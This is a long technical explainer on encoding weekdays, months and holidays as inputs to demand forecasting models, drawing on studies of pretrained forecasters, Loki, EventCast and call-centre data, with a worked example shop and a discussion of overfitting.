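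For Christmas Day, the shop's forecast is the overall average of 107 with neither input, 120 with past demand alone, and 20 with the calendar alone or with both inputs. The calendar contributes ½ · (20 − 107) + ½ · (20 − 120) = −93.5 and past demand contributes +6.5, which together take the forecast from 107 to 20. The calendar accounts for 93.5% of the total when both contributions are counted by absolute size.

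The study split past demand into four blocks and ran each model 32 or 64 times per forecast, once for every combination of inputs. The calendar columns accounted for 20% to 34% of the total movement in the forecast on holidays and at most 14% on other days. This fits the accuracy results, but a large contribution doesn't prove that the forecast is better. On an ordinary Friday in the shop, for example, past demand alone and the calendar alone both give a forecast of 120, so each gets half the credit even though dropping either one wouldn't change the forecast. On ordinary days, the calendar columns contribute more to TimesFM-3's forecasts than to Chronos-2's, yet TimesFM-3 forecasts those days less accurately with target encoding than without it.

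The analysis is more useful for explaining failures. On one holiday in the Madrid data, the weekday average and the holiday average pushed TiRex-2's forecast in opposite directions and nearly cancelled out, so the forecast was too high. In the shop, the 118 and the 20 would conflict in the same way.

Some of the remaining error on holidays comes from the models, not the columns. The researchers gave each model the true future demand as a column, which a regression would copy with a weight of 1. TabPFN-TS-3 and TimesFM-3 nearly did so, with MASEs of 0.03 and 0.08 over all days. Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 had a MASE of 0.30 over all days, and Chronos-2 had a MASE of 0.55 on holidays. No encoding can make such a model fully use a perfect holiday column.

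The encoding also affects which model looks best. With sine and cosine, TimesFM-3's error over all days is 9% lower than Chronos-2's, but with two averages Chronos-2's error is slightly lower. Without added columns, TabPFN-TS-3 is worse than TiRex-2, but with most of the encodings it is better. A forecaster who picks a model from a published ranking may therefore need a different encoding from the one used in the ranking, and should test a few on her own data.

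A forecaster should expect smaller gains than the best scores suggest, because choosing the best of seven encodings after seeing the test results exaggerates the benefit. Results for single series also vary a lot. On Washington's bike rentals, sine and cosine columns raised TabPFN-TS-3's ordinary-day error by 7%, while two averages lowered it by 11%. The study covers no retail sales, no daily data and no horizon longer than a day. It passed every column as a number, so its results don't cover the target encoding that Chronos-2 applies automatically to text such as "Saturday". It also couldn't test the month, because its 49 weeks of history don't cover a full year.

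### Tests that include promotions and weather

Two larger comparisons are closer to retail but mix the calendar with other inputs. Meyer and colleagues measured an average gain of 6.3 points for t0 on the 30 *fev-bench* tasks with known-future covariates. The covariates improved the forecasts on 19 tasks and worsened them on 11. The largest increase in error was 15%, on a 15-minute electricity series with weather covariates.

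In this comparison, covariates cut the error by 43% on daily sales at Rossmann, a European drugstore chain, but changed it by less than 2% on weekly and monthly retail sales in M5. Both datasets include holidays or special events, but the Rossmann data also includes planned promotions and each shop's opening days. Because a closed shop sells nothing, an opening-day column alone could account for much of the 43%, and promotions for much of the rest.

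The M5 figure is no more useful for judging weekday effects, because weekly and monthly totals combine all the weekdays. The covariates didn't include the month either.

The 11 tasks that got worse are also hard to interpret, because their covariates may have been useless, or useful but in a form that t0 handles badly. Kreusel and colleagues point out that *fev-bench* stores categories as numbers in some tasks and as text or true/false values in others, and that each model's software treats these types differently. In their own experiment, changing the encoding turned a gain into a loss.

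Ansari and colleagues made a similar comparison when they introduced Chronos-2. They divided *fev-bench* into 32 tasks with a single target series and no covariates, 26 with several targets, and 42 with covariates. The covariate tasks gained the most when the model could use its additional inputs. But in that run Chronos-2 also shared information between series, whereas in the run without covariates it forecast each series separately. Part of the gain may come from that sharing, although the gain was smaller on the tasks without covariates.

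Ansari and colleagues also looked separately at 17 retail tasks and 16 energy tasks with covariates. In both groups Chronos-2 clearly beat TabPFN-TS, which can use known-future covariates, and TiRex, which can't use any. To illustrate the retail gain, they chose the retail task where it was largest, forecasting weekly Rossmann sales for the next quarter. Adding covariates turned an almost flat, very uncertain forecast into one that follows the actual ups and downs. The covariates in this task again include promotions and opening days as well as holidays. These results are good evidence that a retailer should enter its plans into the model, but little evidence of how much of the benefit a plain weekday column would bring.

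Electricity tests often have the same problem with temperature. Meyer and colleagues made day-ahead forecasts of hourly demand in the Australian state of Victoria for the last two months of 2024. With three weeks of history, Chronos-2 had an average error of 349 megawatts using temperature and a holiday flag. Two pretrained models that used neither had average errors of 457 and 477 megawatts. Because the comparison is between different models, it doesn't isolate the effect of these inputs. The test also used the temperatures that actually occurred, which a forecaster wouldn't have known the day before.

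### Time columns in TabPFN-TS

Hoo and colleagues isolated the time columns more cleanly by running TabPFN-TS on 81 tasks from *GIFT-Eval*, a forecasting benchmark, with different combinations of the running index, the calendar columns and the cycles detected in the past data. Forecasts using only the index or only the detected cycles were much less accurate than those using all three. The calendar columns alone did better because they include the year, which also tracks the passage of time. Adding either the calendar columns or the detected cycles to the index improved the forecasts, and using all three gave the most accurate results.

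Calendar columns and detected cycles probably complement each other. A calendar column identifies the weekday even when the history is too short or noisy for a program to detect a seven-day cycle. Detection finds cycles that don't follow the Gregorian calendar, such as tides.

This is stronger evidence for calendar columns than the results for TimesFM-3, but TabPFN-TS is an unusual kind of model. It treats the past as a table whose row order has no meaning, so without time columns it could not distinguish a Saturday in 2024 from last Tuesday. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 process demand in sequence and can use the position of a value to find demand from a week earlier. The result also covers all eight calendar cycles together, from the second of the minute to the month of the year, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

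Hoo and colleagues also tested covariates on artificial series in which they knew the true effect. Adding pulse covariates, which are zero except for brief spikes, much like a holiday flag, cut the error substantially. Covariates that followed a straight line didn't help, because TabPFN-TS can't forecast beyond the range of past demand.

The formula in the paper's main text divides the position in a cycle by the cycle's length, but the algorithm in its appendix divides by the length minus one, which could cause errors. With weekdays numbered 0 to 6, the algorithm calculates sin(2πd/6) and cos(2πd/6), so Monday and Sunday both get a sine of 0 and a cosine of 1. A model with only this pair of columns would forecast 90 units for both days, although the shop sells 100 on Mondays and 80 on Sundays. Midnight and 11 p.m. also share a code, as do January and December, so the month columns would be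 the same throughout the manager's horizon.

The detected cycles can correct this, because they would include an accurate seven-day pair whenever the weekly pattern is strong enough to detect. The other columns can help too, so the effect on accuracy may be small. But a simpler model using the same formula would lose the distinction. Prior Labs divides the month by 12 in its own guide to date columns, and OpenSTEF, a library for forecasting electricity load, divides the weekday by seven.

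### What a month column can add

None of these experiments changes the month column alone. A rough calculation shows when it should matter. Take again the smooth yearly wave that lifts demand 30 units above average on 1 January and lowers it 30 units below average in early July. A model that knows only recent demand in effect assumes that the wave stays where it is. These are the largest errors that this assumption can cause:

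| Days between last known sales and forecast day | Largest error from ignoring the wave |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 units |
| 7 | 3.6 units |
| 28 | 14.3 units |
| 91 | 42.3 units |
| 183 | 60 units |

For a forecast one day ahead, recent demand already contains nearly everything the month could add, so the study of the seven encodings would probably have found little benefit from a month column even with several years of history. At 28 days, leaving out the month can cause an error larger than the shop's day-to-day scatter, and for an order placed half a year ahead the month is essential. But if demand changes suddenly, such as when sales drop by a third after Christmas, even a forecast made the day before needs a calendar column.

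With less than a year of history, each month occurs at most once, so a model can't separate the effect of March from anything else that happened that March, and it has no information about the effect of months that haven't occurred yet. Pretrained models can have this problem even when the available history is long, because they may use only part of it. In Hoo and colleagues' tests, TabPFN-TS used at most the latest 4,096 observations, which is 11 years of daily data but only 171 days of hourly data.

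The benchmark forecasts in the study by Kreusel and colleagues indicate roughly how much accuracy a forecaster loses by using weekday averages without seasonal or recent information. With 49 weeks of history, the average by hour and weekday had an ordinary-day MASE of 1.088. With only 12 weeks, about a quarter of the data, it had a MASE of 0.962, slightly better than the seasonal naive forecast. The longer average includes days from every season, while the shorter one stays close to the current level.

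The longer average loses the most accuracy where the season matters most. For Washington's bike rentals, its MASE is 1.45, compared with 1.12 for the seasonal naive forecast. For water use in Alicante, the average is more accurate, with a MASE of 0.75 against 0.90. A month column could bring the bike forecasts closer to the right level for the season, but so would a few weeks of recent rentals, and the study doesn't show which would do better.

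Longer histories help models that read the season from past demand. Ansari and colleagues trained Chronos-2 first with up to 2,048 past values and then with up to 8,192, and the longer version was more accurate, particularly on *GIFT-Eval*, which has many hourly and more frequent series with long cycles. When Meyer and colleagues shortened t0's history to 64 values, the error rose by 42% on hourly series, for which 64 values cover less than a week, but by only 3.7% on daily and slower ones. Nine weeks of daily data are too short to show a yearly pattern, so losing that pattern seems to have raised the error only slightly, though this group also includes weekly and monthly series, for which 64 values cover more than a year.

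With several years of records, the month column and past demand differ less in usefulness. The closest evidence is the older statistical work on seasonal dummies. In the comparison by Paap, Franses and Hoek, neither quarterly dummies nor yearly differences did better in every country. That suggests a month column is worth testing when the history covers several years and the horizon is more than a few weeks, with recent demand kept in the model in case the seasonal pattern has changed.

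## Holidays: how much they matter and how finely to describe them

Most years have few public holidays, so even large errors on those days may hardly change the yearly average. A study of heat demand in *Short-Term Load Forecasting by Artificial Intelligent Technologies*, a book on energy forecasting, found that local holiday data reduced the annual error very little, although operators of district heating know that their forecasts tend to be poor at Christmas and on New Year's Eve. In the test of seven encodings, however, about 13 holidays accounted for most of Chronos-2's improvement. The weight of holidays depends on r, the average error on a holiday divided by the average error on an ordinary day. With 13 holidays a year:

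holiday share of the year's total error = 13·r / (13·r + 352)

If forecasts are equally good on holidays and ordinary days, r (the average holiday error divided by the average ordinary-day error) is 1 and holidays account for 3.6% of the total error. Chronos-2 without calendar columns had an r of about 3.5, which raises the holiday share to 11%. For the example shop, weekday averages without a holiday flag miss by 100 units on a Friday holiday and by 7.1 on an ordinary day, so r is 14 and the share is 34%. Heat demand probably has a low r because people heat their homes on holidays too.

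The average also ignores the consequences of an error. A baker who bakes 120 loaves for a day on which customers buy 20 has to throw 100 away. Mistakes about holidays also spread to other days, as the shop's forecast for 8 January showed. Ziel wrote in his competition paper that handling holidays well can improve accuracy substantially even on non-holidays. Zimmermann and Ziel cite his earlier German case study, *Modeling public holidays in load forecasting* (2018), for the main difficulty, which is how rarely each holiday comes.

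### Where a single flag goes wrong

With one 0/1 column for all holidays, a regression changes the forecast by the same amount every time. Holidays differ too much for that.

Some holidays affect demand differently because of how the calendar sets their dates. Easter Monday fell on 6 April in 2026 and will fall on 29 March in 2027, but it is always a Monday, so a weight estimated from past years applies directly to the next. Zimmermann and Ziel found that such weekday holidays have a stable effect on electricity demand. The effect of fixed-date holidays such as Christmas varies with the weekday, so Ziel and Steinert use separate columns for the two groups. Holidays that follow a lunar calendar change both date and weekday. Eid al-Fitr, which ends the Muslim fasting month of Ramadan, fell at the end of March in 2025 and around 20 March in 2026, because the Islamic year is about 11 days shorter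 than the Gregorian one. Using a month column or last year's dates would therefore mark the wrong days.

The official day off can also differ from the day people celebrate. In 2026 the Fourth of July was a Saturday, so American federal offices closed on Friday 3 July. A forecast for an office canteen needs a holiday variable for the Friday, and a forecast for a shop that sells barbecue food needs one for both days, probably with different weights.

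Bridge days are working days that many people take off because they lie between a holiday and a weekend. Wagner and colleagues define them as Fridays after a Thursday holiday, Mondays before a Tuesday holiday, and all days between public holidays. A fixed-date holiday creates a single bridge day only in years when it falls on a Tuesday or Thursday. Christmas 2025 was a Thursday, so 26 December 2025 was a bridge day for the example shop. Christmas 2026 is a Friday and creates none. A flag for "the day after Christmas" would mark both dates the same way, although 26 December 2026 is an ordinary Saturday.

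Regional holidays cause trouble when the forecast covers a whole country. Ziel and Steinert include Epiphany, Corpus Christi and All Saints' Day, which are public holidays in only some German states. A shop can simply use the list for its own state. For national demand, the forecaster can replace the 0/1 flag with the share of the population that has the day off:

holiday column on day t = Σ (over regions r) share of population in r · (1 if day t is a holiday in r, otherwise 0)

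A population-weighted column for All Saints' Day would have a value a little under 0.6 on that day, because the five of Germany's 16 states where it is a holiday have that share of the population.

Holidays also change demand on the days around them. *EventCast* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that online orders in four countries surged before religious and cultural holidays and dropped during them, while public holidays lowered orders by 30% to 50%. Closures shift purchases to neighbouring days. Suppose the example shop is shut on a Friday holiday. Of the 120 units it would have sold, customers buy 60 the day before and 30 the day after, and the other 30 are lost. Sales rise to 160 on Thursday and 180 on Saturday. With a flag on Friday alone, the forecast is 60 units too low on Thursday and 30 too low on Saturday.

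Closures also need a column of their own. Zero sales on a closed day do not show how much customers wanted to buy, and averaging them with the 20 units sold on an open holiday gives a figure that is wrong for both. It is safer to leave closed days out of the training data and forecast zero whenever the manager knows the shop will be shut. The rush on the day before a closure still needs a column.

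Finally, a holiday can raise sales of one product and lower those of another. Suppose the shop sells 10 bags of charcoal and 110 sandwiches on a normal Friday, but 15 bags and 5 sandwiches on a holiday. The total falls by 100, as before, but the right weights are +5 for charcoal and −105 for sandwiches. If the manager forecasts the total correctly and divides it in the usual proportions, she expects to sell fewer than two bags of charcoal. So a regression needs a separate holiday weight for each product or category.

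### Ways to code a holiday

The most direct solution is one flag per holiday:

holiday effect on day t = Σ_j β_j · I_j(t)

I_j(t) is 1 if day t is holiday j and 0 otherwise, so each of the J holidays has its own weight β_j. The sum can include the days around each holiday, from a days before to b days after:

holiday effect on day t = Σ_j Σ (k = −a to b) β_{j,k} · I_j(t − k)

For Christmas, k = −1 is 24 December and k = 1 is 26 December. How wide the window should be depends on the country and the season. In the appendix to *Regularization methods for the short-term forecasting of the Italian electric load* (2021), the windows include two days on each side of national holidays such as 1 May, Thursday to Monday at Easter, every day from 22 December to 6 January, and three weeks around 15 August, when much of Italy is on holiday. Together they cover up to 66 days, or 18% of the year. Zimmermann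 and Ziel note that the Christmas period has a less visible effect on demand in France because the country relies so heavily on electric heating.

Grouping similar days under one flag gives them a shared weight. Berk and Müller, in *Electricity load forecasting*, use one column each for Mondays, Fridays, midweek days, Saturdays, Sundays, public holidays, bridge days, and the summer and winter holiday periods. A Monday that is a public holiday or bridge day gets that type instead of the Monday type. Wagner and colleagues use three groups: public holidays, bridge days, and partial holidays, which include regional holidays and the week of Christmas. According to the literature review in Huber's *Data-driven Decision Support for perishable Goods* (2019), Soares and Medeiros (2008) distinguished 15 types of day in electricity demand, including the days before and after a holiday, and Panapakidis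 (2016) used an algorithm to group special days by the shape of their demand.

Relabeling each holiday as a Sunday adds no weights to the model, but it suits electricity and traffic forecasts better than forecasts for the example shop.

Instead of marking particular days, a column can measure the distance to a holiday:

days to next = (date of the next holiday) − t

days since last = t − (date of the last holiday)

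Forecasters often cap both numbers, for instance at 7, because a holiday 40 days away has no more effect than one 30 days away. A tree can split on these columns wherever sales change. A linear regression would draw a straight line, as if each day closer to the holiday added the same number of units. A decaying column works better there:

decay before = exp(−(days to next) / s), set to 0 on the holiday itself

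The number s controls how fast the effect fades. With s = 1.44 it halves with each extra day. Suppose customers stock up before Christmas and the shop sells 10 extra units on 22 December, 20 on the 23rd and 40 on the 24th. One weight of 80 reproduces all three figures:

| Date | Days to next holiday | Days since last (at most 7) | Decay before | Extra units forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December | 3 | 7 | 0.125 | 10 |
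| 23 December | 2 | 7 | 0.25 | 20 |
| 24 December | 1 | 7 | 0.5 | 40 |
| 25 December | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 26 December | 6 | 1 | 0.016 | 1 |
| 31 December | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 40 |

As the last row shows, the column doesn't distinguish Christmas from New Year's Day, so the model forecasts the same rush before both. If the shop has no rush on 31 December, the manager needs a separate decay column for Christmas.

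For ten public holidays, the methods need very different numbers of weights:

| Method | Weights | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday as a Sunday | 0 | Holidays sell like Sundays |
| One flag | 1 | Every holiday has the same effect |
| Flag plus decay before and after | 3 | The days around every holiday follow the same pattern |
| Flags for public, partial and bridge days | 3 | All days in a group are alike |
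| One flag per holiday | 10 | Each holiday has the same effect every year |
| Window of two days on each side, per holiday | 50 | Each holiday and the days around it repeat every year |

A shop with two years of records has only two days of data for estimating each of the 50 weights in the last row, so a finer description of holidays isn't automatically better.

### Nine codings for a call centre

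In *The Impact of Special Days in Call Arrivals Forecasting* (2016), Barrow and Kourentzes compared nine ways of coding special days on the same data. They used two series of half-hourly counts of sales calls to a European entertainment company, from June 2012 to June 2014. Company staff marked 87 special days in the first series and 115 in the second, or roughly one day in eight and one in six. These include bank holidays, but there are too many for most of them to be public holidays. Mailings, other promotions and phone system faults also produce unusual days.

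The researchers first tested eleven methods that had no information about special days, using each to forecast the next 48 half-hours from every possible origin in the last 100 days. The most accurate overall was a neural network that used past calls and sine-cosine pairs for the time of day and week. On special days, however, averaging the same half-hour from recent weeks gave an error only 0.909 times the network's, though this method was 28% worse than the network on ordinary days.

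They then added the special days to the network in nine ways, and to an exponential smoothing model with a daily and a weekly cycle. Because demand on a special day differs in shape as well as in volume, most of the codings describe the 48 half-hours of the day. All errors are relative to the uncoded network on the same days:

| Coding | Network, special days | Network, ordinary days | Smoothing, special days | Smoothing, ordinary days |
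|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.924 | 1.196 |
| One flag for the whole day | 0.931 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 1.193 |
| 48 flags, one per half-hour | 0.844 | 0.927 | 1.190 | 1.790 |
| 47 flags | 0.850 | 0.919 | 1.190 | 1.782 |
| Half-hour flags, stepwise selection | 0.867 | 0.933 | 1.190 | 1.795 |
| Half-hour flags, backward selection | 0.862 | 0.935 | 1.089 | 1.566 |
| Half-hours numbered 1 to 48 | 0.926 | 0.954 | 0.944 | 1.192 |
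| Sine and cosine over the day | 0.889 | 0.992 | 1.038 | 1.536 |
| Average shape of all special days | 0.944 | 0.987 | 1.002 | 1.193 |
| Separate models | 1.055 | 0.997 | 1.188 | 1.192 |

With 47 flags describing the same days in more detail, the network's overall error fell from 1.000 to 0.898. It then beat the weekly average on special days too, and its errors on ordinary days fell by 8%, which supports Ziel's remark about non-holidays. But the same flags raised the smoothing model's overall error from 1.119 to 1.604.

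The smoothing model can only add a fixed number of calls for each flag. If a bank holiday halves the calls at 10 a.m. and a mailing doubles them, a single weight for "10 a.m. on a special day" averages two opposite effects. The wrong correction probably distorts the model's running estimates of level and season, which would explain why forecasts worsened most on ordinary days.

In the network, the effect of a flag depends on the other inputs. Barrow and Kourentzes show this with a tiny network, a single flag and an artificial series with two unusual periods, one above the expected value and one below it. Each unit in the network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Switching on the flag lowers the sum by 2.77 in both periods. But past demand puts the two sums at different points on the curve, so the unit's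 output falls by 0.86 in one period and 0.36 in the other. With two such units, the network corrects the forecast upwards in one period and downwards in the other.

Training a separate model on special days was the only approach that made the network worse overall. Special days have no common pattern, so there was too little for that model to learn. Huber's review reports a similar result for electricity demand: Wang and Ramsay (1998) trained one model for each type of day, and errors were highest for public holidays, which fall in different seasons.

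These results favour detail, but they depend on information that a manager may not have. Staff labelled the days, and the study assumed that every label was known in advance. This is reasonable for bank holidays and planned mailings but not for system failures, so a manager may not achieve all of the gain on special days in practice. The two series also come from a single company, although a second test on the preceding 100 days led to the same conclusions.

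### Daily sales in shops and bakeries

Most retail research uses weekly totals, which hide much of a holiday's effect. A Friday holiday lowers the example shop's sales by 83% on the day but only by 13% over the week, from 750 units to 650, and a promotion can easily outweigh that. Even studies of daily sales often neglect holidays. According to Huber, Taylor (2007) excluded public holidays from a test on supermarket sales. Arunraj and Ahrens (2015) used holiday flags to forecast banana sales in one shop but didn't examine accuracy on those days.

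Huber's work on bakery chains includes a chapter based on a paper with Heiner Stuckenschmidt about special calendar days, when demand differs greatly from normal. Bakeries need daily forecasts because most baked goods sell only on the day they are baked. Huber and Stuckenschmidt forecast daily demand for each product category in each store, since a customer who can't get one kind of roll often buys another. They sorted the days into types, included special-day variables as inputs, and trained neural networks and LightGBM on all stores together. They also tried treating the task as classification, in which a model predicts the range that sales will fall into instead of a single number.

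Huber concludes that methods of this kind clearly outperform traditional ones if the dataset is large enough. This conclusion covers all days, so it only indirectly supports detailed holiday columns. The data are a better guide to what a bakery needs. Demand peaks on Saturdays and is lowest on Tuesdays and Thursdays. The yearly pattern is weak and consists mostly of public holidays such as Christmas and a slightly quieter summer. For such a chain, twelve month columns would mainly capture holiday effects, less precisely than a holiday list would.

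### Removing past events before adding future ones

The example shop needed a second flag to keep past holidays from lowering its forecasts for ordinary days. In the electricity competition described earlier, Ziel dealt with this problem in a separate step. The organisers supplied no holiday calendar, so he picked likely holidays by eye, such as 17 April and 18 September. He then estimated their effect with a regression and removed it from the past demand data.

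Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Lift Out, Kick In*, correct both past demand and the forecast with a single estimate of each event's effect. Their method, called Loki, takes the effect out of past demand, forecasts from the adjusted figures, and then applies the same effect to future events:

adjusted past demand = past demand · exp(−S)

forecast = model(adjusted past demand) · exp(S)

S is the effect on a logarithmic scale and is 0 when there is no event. For a Friday holiday in the shop, S = log(20/120) = −1.79. Suppose that on Sunday 27 December the manager forecasts New Year's Day by copying the previous Friday, which was Christmas Day:

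with adjustment: 20 · exp(1.79) = 120, then 120 · exp(−1.79) = 20

without adjustment: 20 · exp(−1.79) = 3.3

If she only applies the effect to the future, she counts the holiday twice.

S peaks on the event day and fades before and after it, like the decay columns above. The program adds up tails of several lengths, such as 1, 2 and 4 days, and learns a weight for each. It trains these weights together with the forecasting model, so it uses every forecast error to correct the estimated effects. Shops or districts share the general shape of the response but can differ in its strength.

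Zhu and colleagues tested Loki on five datasets, where it had a lower average absolute error than all 18 competing methods, by 2.2% to 11.7% compared with the best of them. Their ablations, in which they remove one part of the method at a time, are more useful here. They include the same forecasting model without events, and with events as ordinary input columns. Errors are in units of each series' standard deviation:

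| Dataset | Events | Without events | Events as ordinary inputs | Loki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing | Holidays, festivals, social activities, weather | 0.1636 | 0.1612 | 0.1570 |
| Taxi traffic in Beijing | Holidays | 0.1228 | 0.1227 | 0.1128 |
| M5 | Special events, food-assistance days | 0.1035 | 0.1026 | 0.0958 |
| Rossmann | Promotions, public and school holidays | 0.1871 | 0.1817 | 0.1365 |
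| Bike rentals in Seoul | Holidays | 0.3349 | 0.3246 | 0.3238 |

Loki's largest gain, 27% at Rossmann, probably owes more to promotions than to holidays. The Beijing data are the cleanest test because holidays are the only events in them. Adding holiday columns as ordinary inputs barely changed the error there, while Loki cut it by 8%. A version that added future holiday effects without removing past ones had an error of 0.1802, 47% higher than when holidays were ignored altogether. Each forecast uses the previous week to predict one day. During a long holiday, that week already contains low demand, so this version probably counted the holiday drop twice, as with the 3.3 units above.

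In the ride-hailing data, Loki's improvement over the model without events also depended on when events occurred. Loki reduced the error by 1.75% when there was no event in the past four weeks of data or the week ahead, 2.4% when there was one only in the past, 3.4% when there was one only in the week ahead, and 6.25% when there were events in both periods, where double counting is possible.

To check the estimated effects, Zhu and colleagues inserted artificial events with known effects into real data. When the effect was a percentage change, Loki removed it from the past data almost completely, with an error at least 93% lower than with no correction. When the effect was a fixed number of units, an additive version of Loki was several times more accurate than the multiplicative one. With real events, the multiplicative version did better on all five datasets.

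Some of these results are based on few events. The Seoul data cover one year, with only eight holiday periods for training and three for testing, and the rental service was closed for under 1% of the hours in the training data but almost 13% of those in the test data. The most accurate version on the Seoul data removed the effects of past holidays but added none for future ones. The M5 test covers a single 28-day period for each of 70 series. The ride-hailing test also used actual weather instead of forecasts.

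### Event descriptions from a language model

Each method so far requires someone to decide which type a day belongs to. Hu and colleagues, most of whom work at ByteDance, give that task to a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text. EventCast draws on a database that the sales teams of an online marketplace already keep, with holiday lists, campaign dates and free-text notes full of abbreviations and typos. For each future date, the language model answers a fixed list of questions:

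- Is the date in a holiday, and on which day of it?
- Is the holiday national or does it apply to one state?
- Should one expect shopping or travel?
- Which campaigns and free-shipping offers are running?
- Will demand surge, fall or stay normal?

One example is the Sultan of Johor's birthday, a holiday in a single Malaysian state. The language model identifies it as regional, so the rest of the country gets no holiday effect. It doesn't forecast the number of orders. A smaller network turns the answers into numbers, combines them with the past 14 days of data, and makes two forecasts, one for the trend and one for the event:

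forecast = 0.4 · trend forecast + 0.6 · event forecast

The researchers tested it on daily orders in 160 regions from January to August 2025, one to four days ahead. About 38% of the days with events had at least two at once, most often free shipping and seller incentives. A flag per event can't represent such combinations unless the forecaster adds a column for each pair.

On days with events, EventCast had an average error of 0.619 in normalised units, 45% lower than the 1.123 of the best competitor, a pretrained model called ChronosX. The reduction ranged from 17% to 57% by country. Over all days it was only 7%. Removing the event information from EventCast raised its error on event days from 0.67 to 1.55 for forecasts one day ahead, and from 0.62 to 3.63 for forecasts four days ahead. Recent orders help predict tomorrow's demand even during a campaign, but they are little help in predicting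 demand during a holiday that starts in three days.

Event information didn't help every model. It raised the one-day-ahead error of iTransformer, a neural network that received the same answers in extra columns, from 1.16 to 1.49. Hu and colleagues suspect that the added columns obscured the signal from recent demand. Kreusel and colleagues gave the same explanation for Chronos-2's trouble with one-hot columns.

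All competitors in the main test also received the language model's output, so the 45% measures how well EventCast's network uses it. The comparison with and without events measures how much that information helps. Neither tests whether the language model's output is more useful than a person's spreadsheet of holidays and campaign dates. The output also includes a rough forecast, such as "demand surge", which a plain list doesn't.

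The results also don't separate holidays from promotions, which made up about twice as large a share of the events. With eight months of data, each yearly holiday occurs only once, so the network can't learn about Eid from the previous Eid. It has to rely on other holidays, other regions, and the language model's information about how people spend the day. Such a system may be most useful for holidays with no past example, since there is no data from which to estimate the weight of a flag for them.

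## Overfitting: how many calendar effects the data can support

A calendar effect estimated from a few days of sales contains a good deal of chance variation, and a model overfits when it carries that variation into its forecasts. The risk depends mainly on how often each calendar label has occurred and under how many different circumstances, and much less on the number of rows in the table.

### What two years of records contain

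By 31 December 2026 the example shop will have two full years of daily sales, or 730 rows. They include 104 Fridays, two Decembers and two Christmas Days.

Suppose sales scatter around their pattern with a standard deviation of 15 units, somewhat more than in the earlier examples. The average of n such days misses the true value by a typical amount called the standard error:

standard error = 15 / √n

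For Fridays this is 15/√104, about 1.5 units, which is accurate enough for any order the shop will place. For Christmas Day it is 15/√2, or 10.6 units.

The same formula gives 15/√62 = 1.9 units for December, and that figure is far too optimistic. If roadworks kept customers away for most of December 2025, the shop had 31 poor days with one cause. Suppose each month as a whole is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 8 units, on top of the daily scatter. Then:

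standard error of a month effect = √(8²/months + 15²/days) = √(64/2 + 225/62) = 6.0

Nearly all of this error comes from the first term, which shrinks only as more years of data accumulate. With these figures, a whole December gives about as much information as four single days from four different Decembers, and it would take about 18 years of data to bring the error down to 2 units. A regression that treats the days as independent would give a standard error of 1.9, so a December effect of 8 units would look four times as large as its standard error when it is only 1.3 times as large. Weekday effects avoid this problem because every week contains each weekday once, so a bad month lowers Fridays and Mondays alike and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

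| Effect | Evidence in two years | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | 104 days | 1.5 |
| December | 62 days in 2 months | 6.0 |
| Christmas Day | 2 days | 10.6 |
| Friday holiday in December | 1 day | 15 |

### Real effects that are better left out

Suppose the shop sells 4 more units a day in December than in an average month. Without a December column, each December forecast is 4 units too low, which adds 16 to the average squared error. With the column, the forecast has an estimation error of about 6 units, which adds 36. The column makes the forecasts worse on average even though the effect is real.

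So adding a column improves the forecast roughly when the true effect is larger than its standard error. Friday and holiday columns easily meet this condition: the Friday effect is 20 units with a standard error of 1.5, and a holiday effect is 80 or 100 units with a standard error of 10.6. Month columns are doubtful for this shop, but a toy shop that doubles its sales in December would need a December column.

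The manager sees only estimates of the effects, and a true effect of 4 can easily be estimated as 12. If she tries twenty columns that have no effect, on average one of them will pass a significance test at the 5% level. *Know your time series*, another chapter of the Kolassa textbook, recommends a handful of good predictors over a large collection of weak ones. It also warns that with short records, finding seasonality that doesn't exist is a much greater risk than missing real seasonality.

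Two studies had too little weekly data to estimate some holiday effects reliably. *The Impact of Climatic Factors on Respiratory Pharmaceutical Demand* (2025) compared Greek demand for respiratory medicines in Christmas and New Year weeks with demand in all other weeks. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from about −8,500 to +34,800, so the effect could have been zero or large. In preliminary tests with Prophet, holiday variables did not improve the forecasts and sometimes made them slightly worse. *Multivariate Dynamic Modeling for Bayesian Forecasting of Business Revenue* (2021) reports clear holiday effects in some retail categories, but also reports that two years of data were too little to estimate a separate effect for each holiday week. One stopgap it describes is to treat those weeks as missing, which protects the estimates for ordinary weeks but provides none for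 holidays.

Weekly totals make holidays harder to measure. In the example shop, a Friday holiday lowers both the day's sales and the week's by 100 units. But the scatter of a weekly total is 15 × √7, about 40 units, even if the days are independent, compared with 15 for a single day. After two such holidays, the standard error is 28 units instead of 10.6. A manager with daily records should therefore estimate holiday effects from those, even if she orders by the week.

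### Columns that the records cannot separate

Other columns fail because two explanations fit the past equally well. Suppose a shop has been open for one calendar year, and its average daily sales rose by 2 units every month, from 100 in January to 122 in December. The forecast for next January is 124 if the rise is growth and 100 if it is seasonal. Both explanations fit the twelve averages perfectly, so a regression with a trend and month columns has no unique solution, just as one with seven weekday columns and an intercept has none.

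A few more months of data help only a little. *Seasonal decomposition of short time series* (Hyndman, 2018) uses 20 monthly values, from August 2016 to March 2018. An intercept, a trend and eleven month columns would need 13 weights. April to July occur only once, so their columns would fit those four values exactly, whatever caused them, and the trend would depend entirely on the eight months that occur twice. Hyndman instead uses a trend and a few Fourier pairs. Selection by AICc gives one pair, which leaves four weights in all. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each value from all the others, gives two pairs. With so few pairs, the model blurs any sharp peak.

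*Know your time series* gives 17 months as the minimum history for exponential smoothing with monthly seasonality. The model has 16 quantities to estimate (a level, a trend, eleven free seasonal values and three smoothing weights) and needs at least one more observation than that. Hyndman and Kostenko (2007), in *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, stress that reaching the minimum doesn't ensure a good estimate, because the amount of data needed depends on the noise.

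Year columns cause problems when the forecast extends into a new year. Suppose the shop averaged 100 units in 2025 and 110 in 2026. If the regression has a 0/1 column for 2026, that column is 0 from 1 January 2027, and the forecast falls back to the 2025 level of 100. If the year is entered as a number, the forecast rises to 120. Two years of data aren't enough to tell which is right, or whether the extra 10 units in 2026 were a temporary fluctuation.

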